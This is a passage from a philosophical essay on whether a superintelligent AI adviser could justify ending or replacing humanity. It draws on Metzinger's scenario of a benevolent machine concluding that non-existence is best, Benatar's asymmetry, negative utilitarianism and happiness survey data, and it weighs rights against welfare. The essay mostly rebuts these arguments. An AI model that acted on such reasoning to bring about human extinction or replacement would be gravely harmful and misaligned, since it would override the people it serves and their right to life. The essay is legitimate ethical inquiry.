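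These views also stop protecting humans once the machines exist, because the machines are then existing beings too. That may be a reason not to build them, as the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) allows that some utilitarian theories give people a duty to create such minds, but argues that stronger reasons override it. She argues that manufacturing the machines would damage the environment and use up rare metals they need to survive, endangering them as well as people. This is a serious objection to building them quickly with current technology, but it would be much weaker if a superintelligence found materials that were easier to replace.

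### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that applies even where nobody dies. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, not merely to produce as much value as possible. Someone who loves an old library values that library, not just the amount of value it contains, so she doesn't think it would be fine to demolish it whenever a slightly better one could replace it. Cohen didn't think such reasons were absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify a loss.

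If humanity is valuable, Cohen's view gives people a reason to keep it even when its successors would fare better. This reason differs from Williams's loyalty to one's own species because it doesn't depend on being human. A superintelligence could recognize it, just as someone who has never visited the library can see why it shouldn't be demolished. If so, an adviser that considered only total welfare would have overlooked something about which outcome is better or what people should do.

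It is less clear how large a human population this reason supports preserving. A small one might be enough, as a few thousand speakers can keep a language alive. The reason would still rule out extinction in the worked example if preserving humanity is worth more than the 0.0009 units lost by leaving humans their share. But the loss grows with the size of the reserve, and setting aside an entire galaxy would be far harder to justify than setting aside one planet.

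Conservatism can allow some changes that people accept, although it may also seem to rule them out. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for human continuity but accepts extremely gradual improvement, provided each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. The essay contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become wise, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. On this view, how the successors arise matters as well as how well they live. *Homo sapiens* might also disappear through gradual improvement, but no one would have discarded the species in favour of something better.

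### Whether machines feel anything

None of this is a reason for replacement if artificial minds have no welfare. Shiller assumes that they could be conscious and admits that he can't properly defend the assumption. He suggests that if brain activity produces human behaviour, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then artificial creatures could act just as people do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think they had experiences too. He finds it very reasonable to reply that we could never know whether a machine was conscious. But he points out that this reply doesn't settle the moral question, since anyone who relies on it might have to accept replacement if the science improved.

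Uncertainty about whether the machines feel anything doesn't by itself lead a total utilitarian to spare humanity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and that they are ten times as efficient as people at producing wellbeing. Giving them everything then has an expected total of 5, compared with 4.9996 if humans are left 0.01%. The ranking changes only if the chance falls below 10%, or below one in a million if the machines are a million times as efficient.

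These averages don't show how bad a mistake would be. If humans are gone and the machines feel nothing, the universe might contain factories and proofs but no one who enjoys anything, and nobody would be left to notice the error. A decision-maker cautious about such risks has a strong reason to keep people. Even one who only maximizes the expected sum has some reason to wait if further research could settle whether machines feel anything, because people can still replace themselves later but can't reverse the decision once they are gone.

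If a machine behaved as though it were in pain, that wouldn't prove it could feel pain. A system that has learned from human writing could describe pain convincingly without ever having felt it. AI Frontiers says that evidence of pain-like behaviour is beginning to emerge in current models, but that there is no conclusive proof of sentience.

### When replacement does not count as extinction

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent loss of its potential for a desirable future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or aren't biological. On their definition, humanity would not end if happy machines of sufficient moral status replaced us.

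According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute sometimes separated "x-risk", the risk to Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", the risk to human beings. If all humans died and blissful machines spread through the galaxy, that would be an hx-catastrophe but hardly an x-catastrophe. Without this distinction, two people could both say they want to prevent extinction even though one of them would be content with that outcome.

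It is also hard to say when replacement by AI counts as extinction. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate about extinction, asks whether an AI takeover would still count as extinction if one component of the system had a small amount of moral value. If the definition of extinction depends on which successors are valuable, people must agree about value before they can agree whether humanity has ended.

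The wider definition may be useful for studying the long-term future, but it doesn't help the argument from human benefit. That argument is valid only if "human" has the same meaning throughout. If it means *Homo sapiens*, the human premise excludes the machines' welfare merely because they aren't *Homo sapiens*. If it includes our artificial descendants, their welfare counts, and the death of every *Homo sapiens* could benefit a great many "humans".

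## Whether never existing could be better for people

Even if neither hens nor happy machines can make an outcome good, an adviser could recommend ending humanity for the sake of the people who would be born if it continued. If their lives would be bad for them, sparing them those lives looks like a benefit, and the no-beneficiary premise is false.

### Metzinger's scenario

Metzinger describes a machine that gives people little to complain about. It respects their interests and the values they gave it, advises them on politics, and understands their minds better than they do. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

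1. One of people's highest values is to make all sentient beings as happy as possible.
2. Living creatures almost never achieve a positive balance of happiness over suffering, or even a neutral one.
3. Suffering isn't simply the reverse of joy. It brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control.
4. People therefore hold an even higher value, which they have never put into words: to reduce suffering as far as possible.
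5. No one can suffer from not existing.
6. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

The machine connects the third step with the common belief that helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a contented person happier. It can also explain that people haven't reached the conclusion themselves because they have what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a built-in tendency to do almost anything to go on existing, even when this is irrational.

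Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment. He gives it no probability and admits that the claim about the balance of happiness and suffering may be false. As an alternative to this peaceful ending, he describes "Scenario 2", in which the machine makes human lives good, perhaps by changing how people's brains work. He points out that wild animals would still suffer, but this is no objection if only human benefit counts. An adviser that accepted the human premise and could bring about Scenario 2 would need some other reason to prefer extinction.

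One possible reason is that many people would suffer before the improvement arrived. In FARSIGHT's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, the philosopher David Benatar compares a future implant that removes pain to anaesthesia. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had children knowing that a child might need a tooth pulled or a limb cut off without anaesthesia, and Benatar doubts that the hope of one day having it could have justified all those births. This worry is reasonable if progress is slow. But if a superintelligence could deliver the improvement within twenty years, people could put off having children until then, and humanity wouldn't have to end.

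The machine's argument combines two separate arguments. The first is that lives almost always contain more suffering than happiness. If so, adding up the two is enough to show that having no more people would be better, and the higher value in step 4 is unnecessary. The second is that reducing suffering is all that matters. If so, it makes no difference whether most lives are good, because even a very happy population contains some suffering.

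The belief about urgency gives step 4 only weak support. Suppose you could raise the welfare of either a man at −50 or a woman at +40 by 10 units. Most people would help the man. But many would also help someone at +5 before someone at +40, although neither is suffering. They may want to help whoever is worse off, which doesn't imply that happiness counts for little, or that it would be better if neither person had ever existed. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor mentions that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest happiness and suffering may be strongly symmetrical. Gloor himself sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering is more important, and finds substantial merit in the idea of existence bias.

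Evolution probably gave people a strong will to live, however their lives were going. But it also gave them their aversion to pain, which the machine treats as a good guide to what is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the will to live, it discredits the aversion to pain too. The will to live is also mainly a desire to continue one's own life. Many people who badly want to go on living don't want children, so existence bias doesn't obviously explain why people think it is fine to create someone new.

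### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, who rejects coercion and prefers a gradual, voluntary end to humanity, has a more precise argument that never existing is better. He considers only people we might create, since those who already exist have an interest in continuing to live. He compares what happens if such a person exists with what happens if they don't.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
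|---|---|---|
| Pain and other harms | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure and other benefits | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

According to Benatar, absent pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. So never existing has an advantage and no drawback, while existing has both.

Nearly everyone agrees that present pain is bad, at least considered by itself. A runner may be glad she finished a race on aching legs, but she would probably have been just as glad to finish without the ache. Almost as many people accept that present pleasure is good, though someone who cares only about suffering might say that pleasure merely distracts us from it.

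It is harder to see why the absence of pain is good when nobody exists to be free of it. Benatar could mean that the world is better without the pain, even though this is better for no one. That would be a claim about impersonal value, which is compatible with the no-beneficiary premise. To refute that premise, he has to mean that the absence is good for the person who would have suffered, judged by the interests they would have had.

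But then we should apparently judge absent pleasure in the same way. Someone who would have had toothaches would also have enjoyed swimming in the sea. If their interests count even though they never exist, missing the sea is bad for them. If they don't, avoiding the toothaches isn't good for them. In the table, their interests count for pain but not for pleasure.

A defender of the table can answer that it explains why most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but not wrong to decide against having a happy child. Philosophers call this kind of position the Asymmetry. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that William MacAskill discusses it only very briefly in his book *What We Owe the Future*.

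These beliefs have other explanations. One is that people generally think they have a stronger duty not to harm others than to benefit them. Another is that a child in agony has a complaint against whoever created them, while a child who never exists has no complaint about missing a happy life. Neither explanation requires the absence of pain to be good for anyone. The second explanation also allows people to have children who will be glad to be alive, whereas Benatar thinks having such children is wrong.

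Even if we accept all four cells, the conclusion needs another assumption. Suppose a friend thinks of buying you a concert ticket, decides against it and never tells you. Your evening at home isn't bad, but the concert might still have been better. Similarly, absent pleasure might be worse than enjoyed pleasure without being bad. Suppose a life has pleasures worth 90 and pains worth 10, for a total of 80. Even if we credit never existing with 10 for the absent pain and 0 for the absent pleasure, existing is much better.

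To avoid this, Benatar has to say that pleasure gives existing no advantage over never existing. A single toothache would then make an otherwise blissful life worse than never existing. He may be willing to accept that, but it is hard to believe. Most people would be more confident that the blissful life is worth having than that the table is correct.

### Whether anyone can gain by never existing

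An adviser can argue that some lives are too bad to start without using Benatar's table. Suppose a couple learn that any child they conceive this month will have a disease that causes constant pain and kills her at age three. It is natural to say that never existing would be better for the child.

Taken literally, this claim is puzzling. When we say that one outcome is better for someone than another, we usually mean that she fares better in it. If the child never exists, she doesn't fare well or badly, and she doesn't have a welfare of zero either, just as a bank account that nobody has opened doesn't have a balance of zero. On this view, no one can gain by never existing, however terrible their life would have been. Metzinger's machine is right that nobody can suffer from not existing, but step 5 shows at most that non-existence isn't bad for future people. That isn't enough to support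 the machine's conclusion that non-existence is in their best interest.

One reply starts with the outcome in which the child exists and her life is going very badly. Her parents might then truthfully say that it would have been better for her not to have lived. The comparison is about a real person, because she exists in the world where they make it. If we accept this reply, never existing can be better for someone, which casts doubt on the no-beneficiary premise.

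A more cautious reply is that the child's life would be bad for her, but that never existing wouldn't be *better* for her. Preventing her life would then prevent something bad without benefiting anyone. This reply keeps the no-beneficiary premise but gives up the benefit premise. Almost everyone would agree that it is good if the couple wait a month, even if the child's illness would have affected only her and they won't have another child. So if waiting benefits no one, something can be good without benefiting anyone.

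So a defender of the argument from human benefit has to give something up whichever reply is correct. They could deny that it's good for the couple to wait, but this is very hard to accept.

The literal view also weakens the defender's case against extinction. If nobody can gain by never existing, nobody can lose by it, so the defender couldn't object to extinction on behalf of the billions of people who would otherwise have had happy lives. The complaint that "everyone would lose" would apply only to people who are already alive.

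### Negative utilitarianism

Even if never existing can be better for people with terrible lives, the superintelligence still has to compare their gain with what happy people would miss. Total utilitarianism does this by adding up everyone's welfare. Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and it gives happiness little or no weight.

Suppose three people will live if humanity continues, with lifetime welfare of +90, +90 and −1. The sum is:

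90 + 90 − 1 = 179

Suppose a world has three people, two with happy lives and one whose life has a value of −1. If the three values add up to more than 0, the sum for an empty world, a total utilitarian prefers the world with the three people. A strict negative utilitarian ignores the two happy lives, compares −1 with 0, and prefers the empty world. They would still prefer it if a billion people had lives of +90 and only one had a life of −1.

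Strict negative utilitarianism is more demanding than this, because it counts all suffering, including the suffering in happy lives. Someone with a lifetime welfare of +90 might have had 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If all three lives were like this, they would contain 30 units of suffering, and the empty world would still be better on the strict view. Critics object that the view also implies that it would be better to painlessly blow up the world.

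If happiness counts for a little, the result depends on how little. Let k be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Treating each lifetime total as a single figure, the three lives are worse than nothing only if:

180 − k < 0

So k must be greater than 180. Someone who thinks suffering counts ten times as much as happiness gives the three lives a value of 170 and wants humanity to continue.

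Benatar asks whether people would accept an hour of the worst pain imaginable in return for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure, and says most would refuse. This suggests a large k, at least for severe pain. It may show that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure, which Shulman and Bostrom also think likely, but it doesn't show that ordinary pains count for so much more than ordinary pleasures. Many cancer patients accept months of unpleasant treatment for a few more years of everyday life.

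An adviser might hold that happiness can make up for milder suffering, but that no amount of it can make up for extreme suffering. The *Critique* considers whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering to be one of the most important questions in population ethics. On this view, the small misery of the person at −1 would be no reason to end humanity, but a single case of prolonged torture might be. The view is more plausible than strict negative utilitarianism, but it needs a line between extreme suffering and suffering that is only slightly milder, and it is hard to say why happiness could make up for the milder suffering and not the extreme.

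### Evidence on how good lives are

If we reject both Benatar's table and negative utilitarianism, the adviser has to show that people's lives contain more bad than good. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022 that no one had published a study of how many people have lives above zero, meaning lives they are happy to have lived. But there is indirect evidence.

The Gallup World Poll asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. It typically interviews about 1,000 people in each country every year. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) average the answers for 2023 to 2025. Finland is highest at 7.764 and Afghanistan lowest at 1.446, and 46 of the 147 countries are below 5. The average was significantly higher than in 2006 to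 2010 in 79 countries and significantly lower in 41.

The ladder doesn't mark the neutral point, below which life is not worth living. If that point is 5, the average life in India, at 4.536, is not worth living, but if it is 1, the average life in every country is. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* describe a study that tried to locate the point, but it had only 70 participants, some of whom misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that every point on the ladder is at or above neutral, while a significant minority seemed to think that a life at 0 was infinitely bad. The notes also report that in an earlier edition of the World Happiness Report, about 10% of the world's people placed themselves at 2 or lower. If neutral were slightly above 2, that would be a rough estimate of how many people have bad lives, but nobody knows where neutral is.

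The poll also measures positive emotions by asking about laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting, and negative emotions by asking about worry, sadness and anger. Helliwell and colleagues report that positive emotions are about twice as frequent, though negative ones are becoming more common in every region. An earlier analysis, cited in What We Owe The Future, found that 74% of respondents had more positive than negative feelings on the previous day, and 18% had more negative than positive. These results are hard to interpret because the questions ignore intensity. Someone who smiled once at a joke and was depressed all day would give one positive answer and one negative one.

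Experience sampling, in which researchers contact people at random moments and ask what they are doing, can give a more detailed picture. Fast Company Middle East describes an unpublished study of 8,500 people by the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene, which MacAskill discusses in his book. The psychologists asked people whether they would skip to the end of their current activity if this had no bad consequences. Someone who skipped making tea, for example, would still have made it, but her next experience would be drinking it.

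On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours. This figure comes from critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022), which took it from a newsletter that quotes MacAskill's book. The blogger looked for the original study but couldn't find it.

People might skip an activity just because they are impatient for the next one. You might enjoy the drive to a theme park but still want to skip it because you would enjoy the park more. MacAskill gives two reasons for doubting that this explains the results. People skipped a similar amount in a smaller study that asked them about their day afterwards, when they had nothing to be impatient for. Happier people also skipped less. If everyone were just skipping to something better, happy and unhappy people should skip about equally often.

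Even if all the skipped hours were worse than nothing, the blog post's title would be misleading. People kept 60% of their hours, and a life is bad overall only if the bad hours outweigh the good ones. If the hours people kept were worth +1 each on average, the skipped hours would have to average worse than −1.5 to make the total negative. Making tea or waiting for a bus is usually dull, but hardly as bad as a good conversation is good. For someone in severe pain, the skipped hours could easily be that bad.

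The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Abigail Hoskin, Lucius Caviola and Joshua Lewis, which MacAskill commissioned. It asked people in the United States and India whether their lives contained more happiness than suffering. In the United States, 16% said they had more suffering and about 40% said more happiness. In India, 9% said they had more suffering. MacAskill warns that the respondents don't necessarily represent either country.

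The low figure for India is surprising because India's average on the ladder is more than two points below that of the United States. The surveys used different samples, but the contrast suggests that people can rate their lives far below the best possible without thinking they suffer more than they enjoy. If so, it would be a mistake to treat everyone who rates their life below 5 as having a bad life.

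This evidence suggests that a substantial minority of people have lives with more suffering than happiness. But none of it supports the machine's claim, as applied to people, that creatures "almost never" reach even a neutral balance.

### Whether people misjudge their own lives

Metzinger's machine would answer that people can't be trusted to report how much they suffer. According to Bruno Contestabile's "negative welfare hypothesis", which Metzinger mentions, total welfare may not be positive in any world, and people believe otherwise only because their will to survive distorts their judgement.

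Metzinger also defines a unit of suffering as a moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. People feel this suffering as it happens, but they might fail to discover how such moments add up over a lifetime. Experience sampling is a way to find out. If the machine had better data, it could show people a record of their own moments and let them check it against what they remember of the past hour. The claim would be much less credible if the machine said that people were suffering at moments when they sincerely reported enjoying themselves.

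Benatar describes three biases in how people judge their lives. People tend to remember good things more than bad ones and to expect the future to go better than it does. They compare themselves with others, so they overlook bad things that happen to everyone, such as illness and death. They also adapt to misfortune. Someone who loses the use of their legs rates their life lower at first, but the rating later rises towards its earlier level.

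The optimism that Benatar describes is a good reason to distrust people's answers about their lives as a whole. But one of his examples, that most people say their quality of life is above average, shows only that many of them are wrong about how they compare with others. Most drivers might overrate their driving without being bad drivers. Comparison can also make people overlook good things that everyone has. Few people rate their lives higher because they can see colours or sleep through the night, even though they would miss these things badly.

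People who have adapted to hardship may still be reporting their feelings accurately. What We Owe The Future distinguishes real adaptation, in which a person's feelings return to their earlier level, from a change in how people rate the same feelings. Someone who has been in pain for years might call an average day a 7 because she has forgotten what a painless day is like, which would make her answer misleading. But if a man who can no longer walk feels as cheerful as he did before his accident, his report of feeling cheerful is true.

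Benatar would say that the man is still worse off, whatever he feels. Benatar gives the example of someone who genetically engineers slaves to be content with their position despite great hardship. Most people agree that breeding such slaves would be wrong, but this doesn't show that the slaves' lives are worse than no life at all. It may be wrong because the breeder uses them and denies them their freedom.

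The example suggests that welfare depends on more than how people feel. But if it does, we can no longer assume that a life with more pain than pleasure is bad.

### Goals and meaning

Gloor objects to Metzinger that a view that considers only happiness and suffering leaves out people's life goals and the things that give their lives meaning. For example, a doctor might spend ten years in a refugee camp, where she is tired, frightened and often miserable, and has more bad hours than good. She also saves several hundred lives, which is what she most wanted to do. If achieving her goals makes her own life better, those ten years may have been good for her.

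Metzinger's machine gives goals some weight, since it tries to reduce frustrated preferences as well as pain. But it counts frustration only when people consciously experience it, and it gives less weight to fulfilled goals than to frustrated ones, so the doctor's successes would count for less than her disappointments.

Including goals doesn't guarantee a better result, since someone may enjoy most days and still fail at everything she cared about. Benatar argues that other goods don't make human lives good either. If knowledge makes a life better, he says, we have to judge people on a scale from knowing nothing to knowing everything, and they are obviously near the bottom. He also regards human beings as insignificant in the larger scheme of things.

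This standard seems too high. Knowing much less than everything doesn't make a person's life bad, just as playing less well than a perfect pianist doesn't make a pianist's life bad. A person can also find meaning in raising a child or restoring a boat without believing that it matters to the universe. Korsgaard holds that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. If she is right, omniscience is the wrong standard for people.

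The skipping study is also less troubling if achieving goals can make a life better. Participants could skip an experience only if the activity still took place, which is very different from never having lived it. A student who would gladly skip an evening of revision still wants to have revised, and the evening may make her life better even though she didn't enjoy it.

### What the no-beneficiary premise depends on

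The no-beneficiary premise is that the end of humanity benefits *no* human being. This isn't a truth of logic, since living people could face agony that only the end of humanity would prevent. If never existing can be better for someone, the premise is almost certainly false as it stands. One child with a short and agonizing life would be enough to refute it, and the billions of people who would otherwise be born will surely include many such children.

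The defender can retreat to the claim that the end of humanity doesn't benefit human beings *on balance*. They need this claim to reject the adviser's recommendation, and whether it is true depends on how good people's lives are. Suppose that of every hundred future people, ninety would have lives at +50 and ten would have lives at −20. The total is 4,300, and it would be negative only if the ten bad lives averaged below −450. On a strict negative utilitarian view, however, the restated premise is false even for this fairly happy population.

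The evidence about present lives favours the defender if happiness counts for nearly as much as suffering. But most of the lives that matter here are in the future, and nobody can survey them. According to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Parfit leaned towards thinking that the good in all future history would outweigh the bad, but said only that people's descendants "might" make the future very good.

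A superintelligence could perhaps make a better forecast. If it predicted that nearly everyone's life would be terrible and nothing could be done about it, a defender who relied only on human benefit would have no good answer. If it predicted that one life in ten would be terrible, it would have a strong reason to help people prevent or improve those lives, but a much weaker reason to recommend that the other nine never exist.

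## Killing everyone, dying out by choice, and the empty world afterwards

A superintelligence that recommends ending humanity might be recommending that everyone be killed, or only that people stop having children and live out their lives. Most of us judge these recommendations very differently, but anyone who considers only the world afterwards must judge them alike, because it has no people in it either way.

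### Going extinct and being extinct

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Dying and being dead differ in the same way. One person may dread a painful death without minding that she will one day no longer exist, while another may mind only that he will no longer exist.

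Almost everyone agrees that the process of going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. They disagree about the state that follows, and *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) sorts the positions into three families. On "equivalence views", extinction is exactly as bad as the process. On "further-loss views", it is also bad because of what the world lacks afterwards. On "pro-extinctionist views", the empty world is better than one in which humanity continues, though most people who think so still condemn killing anyone to bring it about. If we graph how bad a catastrophe is as it kills more people, the line rises until the last person dies, then levels off on equivalence views, jumps on further-loss views and drops on pro-extinctionist views.

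Bramble imagines a last generation who all decide to have no children. If they live as well as they would have otherwise, the process of dying out harms nobody. An equivalence theorist then sees nothing bad in the end of humanity, a further-loss theorist may see it as a catastrophe, and a pro-extinctionist sees it as an improvement.

Equivalence theorists can still think that extinction by catastrophe would be worse than other disasters, and not only because more people would die. The last people could not take comfort, as earthquake survivors can, in the thought that others will rebuild and remember. Their despair would be part of the process of going extinct, so it matters on every view.

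### Sidgwick and Parfit on the people who would have lived

Sidgwick, a total utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, because others would have children anyway. But he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If future people would be happy on the whole, a world without them would contain far less welfare, even if nobody suffers while humanity dies out.

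It is hard to say who commits this crime. One couple can't save the species by having children if everyone else has decided against it, so each couple can truthfully say that their choice made no difference. Perhaps a group can do wrong even if none of its members does. Sidgwick's claim about the outcome doesn't depend on who is to blame, because the loss of welfare would be just as large if no one were.

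Parfit tried to show how large the loss is by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third is greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the reverse. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. But those 80 million could have had descendants. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant size, with lives of a hundred years, there would be 500 trillion more people, over 60,000 times the number killed in the 99% war.

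On the narrow person-affecting view, those 500 trillion people lose nothing by never existing. If each death is equally bad, the difference between peace and killing 99% of people is then 99 times as great as the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone. Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors would recover and that their descendants' lives would be good. If those lives would be bad on the whole, their number would strengthen the case for the adviser's recommendation.

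Philosophers who share the intuition that extinction would be the worst outcome have had trouble explaining it. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) examines an explanation by Jeff McMahan. She accepts three of his points but finds the explanation incomplete because it needs a fourth that he has not established.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

Parfit's remark about most people is a psychological hypothesis, as Schubert points out in *Psychology of existential risk* (2018). Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.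 The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Some participants answered this plain version, and others a version with one change. In one version the victims were zebras. In another, people lost the ability to have children but did not die. The researchers reminded another group to consider the long-term consequences, and told the last group that if humanity survived, it would have a very long and very good future. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among participants with the expected ranking, and the size of each full sample.

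| Version | UK public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Loss of the ability to have children | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

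Parfit's prediction was correct. Fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants agreed with him in the plain version, although the change to 80% should, if anything, have made agreeing easier. The first 80% of deaths outnumber the remaining 20% by only four to one, rather than 99 to one.

Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the distant future. The results from the other versions fit this explanation fairly well, though in the American sample, responses to the version about losing the ability to have children did not differ significantly from responses to the plain one. Participants who are reminded of long-term consequences may also guess which answer the researchers want.

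The version with a very good future is harder to interpret. Participants read both that people would be much happier and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so we can't tell which changed their answers. Philosophers who agree that extinction is uniquely bad disagree about whether the reason is the lost happiness or the lost knowledge and culture.

More recent surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked directly whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said yes, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad.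 These results don't clearly count against equivalence views, because a painless extinction can still cut everyone's life short. Most participants were imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they might not object to Bramble's last generation.

### Losses that are not lost happiness

Some philosophers doubt that adding happy people makes the world better, but still think it would be bad for humanity to end. They need something other than future welfare to explain why.

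Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value. He thinks the happiness that possible people would enjoy gives us no reason to create them, but that we do have reason to ensure humanity's survival, much as people have reason to save a language from dying out. Neither goal requires having as many people or speakers as possible.

Scheffler thinks that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, and that almost everything people value, from singing to family celebrations and jokes, depends on human activity and would end with humanity. His reason for continuing humanity resembles Cohen's reason for keeping an old library, but it depends more directly on people's attachments. If a last generation slowly stopped caring about songs and jokes, Scheffler's reason would weaken, but Frick's would not.

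Scheffler also thinks that people who knew the end was near would lose interest in much of what makes their own lives worth living. For example, a medical researcher might see no point in starting a project that would take fifty years. This loss of interest harms people who are alive, so an equivalence theorist can count it too.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, objects that Scheffler's account gives people a reason to preserve their culture but not to develop it. On that account, each generation might as well hand on exactly what it received. Knutzen develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it "would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because some of humanity's long projects are incomplete. Science is the main example. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but the scientific revolution began only a few centuries ago, and each generation builds on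 earlier discoveries. Extinction would be bad partly because it would end this development when it has barely begun.

Only some unfinished tasks are reasons for humanity to continue. Knutzen argues that people ought to build just institutions and make amends for past wrongs, but only on the assumption that there will be people. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending a probe into space, but it is no reason to keep the species going, since nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

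A superintelligence could weaken this argument by finishing the work itself. If the aim is only for somebody to answer the open questions of physics, a machine may do it sooner than people would. This objection is weaker if the aim is for human beings to understand the answers, because a machine can't do that for them, just as a helicopter can't do a mountaineer's climbing for her. But less then seems to be at stake, and it seems doubtful that human understanding of physics could justify continuing if most future lives would be miserable. Knutzen presents the view as exploratory and relies on cautious optimism about where history is heading.

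### Rights and consent

Even if the empty world would be better, it might be wrong to bring it about. Many people think that everyone has a right not to be killed, and that this right limits what others may do for the sake of a better outcome. Painlessly killing a sleeping man would violate this right, even if he had no friends to grieve for him.

People can waive some of their rights, so the adviser might ask for consent and carry out its plan only if people agreed. In practice, though, no vote could make killing everyone permissible. A majority may decide what taxes everyone pays, but it can't waive a dissenter's right to life, and if 99% of people voted to die, the remaining 1% would be 80 million people. Children can't consent, and around a quarter of the people now alive are under fifteen. Parents may consent to surgery for a child because the child will benefit, but hardly anyone thinks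 they may consent to a healthy child's death.

Childlessness is different because each couple decides only for itself. Nobody may forcibly stop couples who want children from having them. This makes a voluntary end to humanity very unlikely, but not wrong.

A girl who is five when the adults around her stop having babies still has a complaint worth considering, because she will grow old in a world with fewer and fewer people and didn't choose this. Dissenters could have a similar complaint if so many others stayed childless that the dissenters' descendants were too few to sustain a population. Both complaints are weaker than a complaint about being killed, and whether either makes the others' choice wrong depends on how much people owe their neighbours when deciding whether to have children.

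### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism explains why some of these complaints count and others don't. As *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) describes it, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon allows people to object to what a principle would do to someone, but not to appeal to impersonal values or to add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

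Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies this to four reasons for thinking that extinction would be wrong:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Rational life and civilization would disappear.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychological traumas.

She argues that only the third and fourth are admissible. The loss of civilization is impersonal, although people's distress about it counts under the fourth. People who are never born have no standpoint from which to object. If they did, we would be acting wrongly all the time, because every possible pairing of egg and sperm is a possible person and we create almost none of them. On her view, extinction would therefore not be wrong if everyone now alive had accepted any bad effects it had on them.

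The same approach applies to someone who wants to end humanity for the sake of nature. He might say that preserving the environment matters so much to his own life that he has a personal reason, not just an impersonal one. Finneron-Burns replies that even if he does, his reason is surely weaker than other people's reasons not to be killed by him.

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that neither contractualism nor Frick's theory implies that possible people have no claim to exist. If some do have a claim, they might be able to reject a principle that allows everyone to stay childless. The argument about eggs and sperm doesn't quite refute this, because it may show only that no particular possible person's claim is strong enough to oblige a couple to have a child they don't want. But a defender of such claims still has to explain how somebody who never exists can have one. The same difficulty arises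 when we say that never existing would be better for a child.

### What a constraint costs

A consequentialist will reply that respecting rights can reduce welfare. Suppose the people now alive would have a combined 50 more units of welfare, and later generations would have −1,000. The total from now on is −950 if humanity continues and 0 if everyone is killed painlessly. Following a rule against killing therefore leaves the world 950 units worse off than it could have been, and this loss falls on real people, because they will be born. The consequentialist may add that if killing is so terrible, we should minimize the number of killings, even when that requires killing someone.

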